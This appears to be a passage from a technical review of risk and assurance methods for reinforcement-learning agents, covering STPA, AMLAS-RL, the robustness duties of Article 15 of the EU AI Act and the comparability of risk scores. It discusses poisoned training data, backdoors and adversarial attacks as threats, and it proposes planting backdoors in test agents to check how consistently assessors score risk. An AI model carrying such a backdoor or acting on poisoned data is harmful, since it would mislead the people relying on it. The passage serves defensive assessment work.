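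The larger problem for security is that they propose testing the sensors with random noise, blocked views and delays rather than deliberate attacks. A developer could keep the list of unsafe actions but test with attacks designed to cause each one. The list would then describe the harmful behaviour specific to this agent and this part of its task, which FRAME does not do.

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, extended STPA to data collection and model training, and demonstrated the method on an automatic emergency braking system. An analyst who includes these steps is more likely to think of poisoned data or a backdoor, which someone studying only the finished drone could easily miss.

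### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It must show that the remaining risk is small enough, while a risk ranking only shows which problem to fix first. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a process and templates for building an assurance case.

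*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts this process for agents as AMLAS-RL. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, planning the data, training the agent, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and a piece of the argument. If the agent fails a requirement during verification, the developers return to an earlier stage.

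A classifier has a fixed dataset that someone can check, but an agent creates its own experience as it learns. The main change in AMLAS-RL is therefore to replace the datasets with a training plan, a plan for the developers' own tests, and a verification plan written by an independent team. If the agent learns in a simulator, the simulator must be accurate and cover the conditions in which the agent will work.

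Imrie and colleagues use the example of a vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones. It must have at least a 0.6 probability of arriving before its energy runs out, and it must spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The third requirement is that it "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1". This presumably limits the chance of a collision to 10% per mission, but read literally it could mean almost the opposite, so two assessors could disagree about whether the same vehicle meets the requirement.

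None of these requirements includes an attacker, but the developer can add one. Suppose the vehicle collides in 8% of ordinary missions and 60% of attacked ones. If 5% of missions come under attack, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 10.6%, so a vehicle that passes the ordinary test fails the requirement. Because the 5% is so uncertain, a separate limit for attacked missions would be easier to verify.

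AMLAS-RL and FRAME appeared shortly before Wu and colleagues wrote that systematic frameworks for assessing risk were lacking. AMLAS-RL is a systematic framework made for reinforcement learning, but it concerns safety in general. FRAME concerns attacks, but its tests don't show how well it works for agents. A developer who wants a framework that is made for reinforcement learning and focuses on attacks has to combine the two by hand.

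### What the EU AI Act requires

Protecting some agents against attacks will become a legal duty in the European Union. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. The page lists poisoned data, poisoned models, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality among the attacks that providers should take measures against.

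The law firm Lewis Silkin quotes the requirement that these systems be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". It adds that the measures must be appropriate to the risks and circumstances. A provider therefore has to judge how serious each risk is, but the article sets no maximum success rate for attacks or formula for scoring risks.

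The Act covers an agent only if its use counts as high-risk. An agent that helps run critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, may qualify, but one that plays Atari games does not. The Act as adopted in 2024 leaves cars and aircraft mainly to separate legislation, so Article 15 does not apply directly to most driving agents.

The duties do not apply yet because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). For uses the Act lists as high-risk, including critical infrastructure, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of the original date of 2 August 2026 (National Law Review). For AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028. In general, a system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design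 changes significantly afterwards.

Delays to the technical standards were one reason for the postponement. *AI Act*, a European Parliament research note updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the expected date for the law to take full effect. The Cypriot newspaper Politis, summarizing the note in *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ*, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One harmonized standard, on quality management, came out in October, and the rest were still in development. Legal 500 warns companies not to expect another extension, because the new dates don't depend on the standards.

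The wording of Article 15 is also open to dispute. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. found shortcomings in the article's provisions and differences between its legal terms and those of machine learning research. They hope their analysis will inform the benchmarks and measurement methods that the article calls for. Until those exist, two providers could use very different tests and both claim an appropriate level of robustness.

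### Making scores comparable

Scores from different assessors are comparable only if they measure the same thing over the same period. A 10% chance of an attempt per year becomes 41% over five years, so one assessor could score the same threat about four times as high as another. Assessors also need to use the same unit of harm, such as euros, injuries or collisions per 1,000 episodes. Labels such as "high" and "very high" are too open to individual interpretation.

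Small differences in judgement grow when a formula multiplies the ratings together. Suppose an attack has five conditions. One assessor rates each at 0.8 and another, slightly more optimistic about the system's security, rates each at 0.6. Their feasibility scores are 0.8⁵ = 0.328 and 0.6⁵ = 0.078, so the first is more than four times the second. A standard could reduce this gap by describing the evidence that justifies each rating.

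FRAME's rescaling also makes its scores unsuitable for choosing the safer of two systems. If the easiest attack on one system has a feasibility of 0.5 and the easiest attack on a better-protected system has a feasibility of 0.005, both get a rescaled value of 1. The rescaled values are still acceptable for ranking threats within one system. Using the same fixed reference points for every system would solve the problem.

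The assessors would also have to test against the same attacker, with the same knowledge, budget and computing power, and define success and detection in the same way. An alarm after a collision should not count as a detection that prevented harm, and a false-alarm rate per step can't replace one per episode. ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy could provide shared names for many of the attacks.

Teams may apply the same scoring method differently. Having several teams independently score the risks of the same agents, with known weaknesses and some planted backdoors, would show how much their scores vary. If one team gives a threat 900 and another gives it 9,000, a buyer shouldn't treat a supplier's score of 1,440 as better than a competitor's 2,700.
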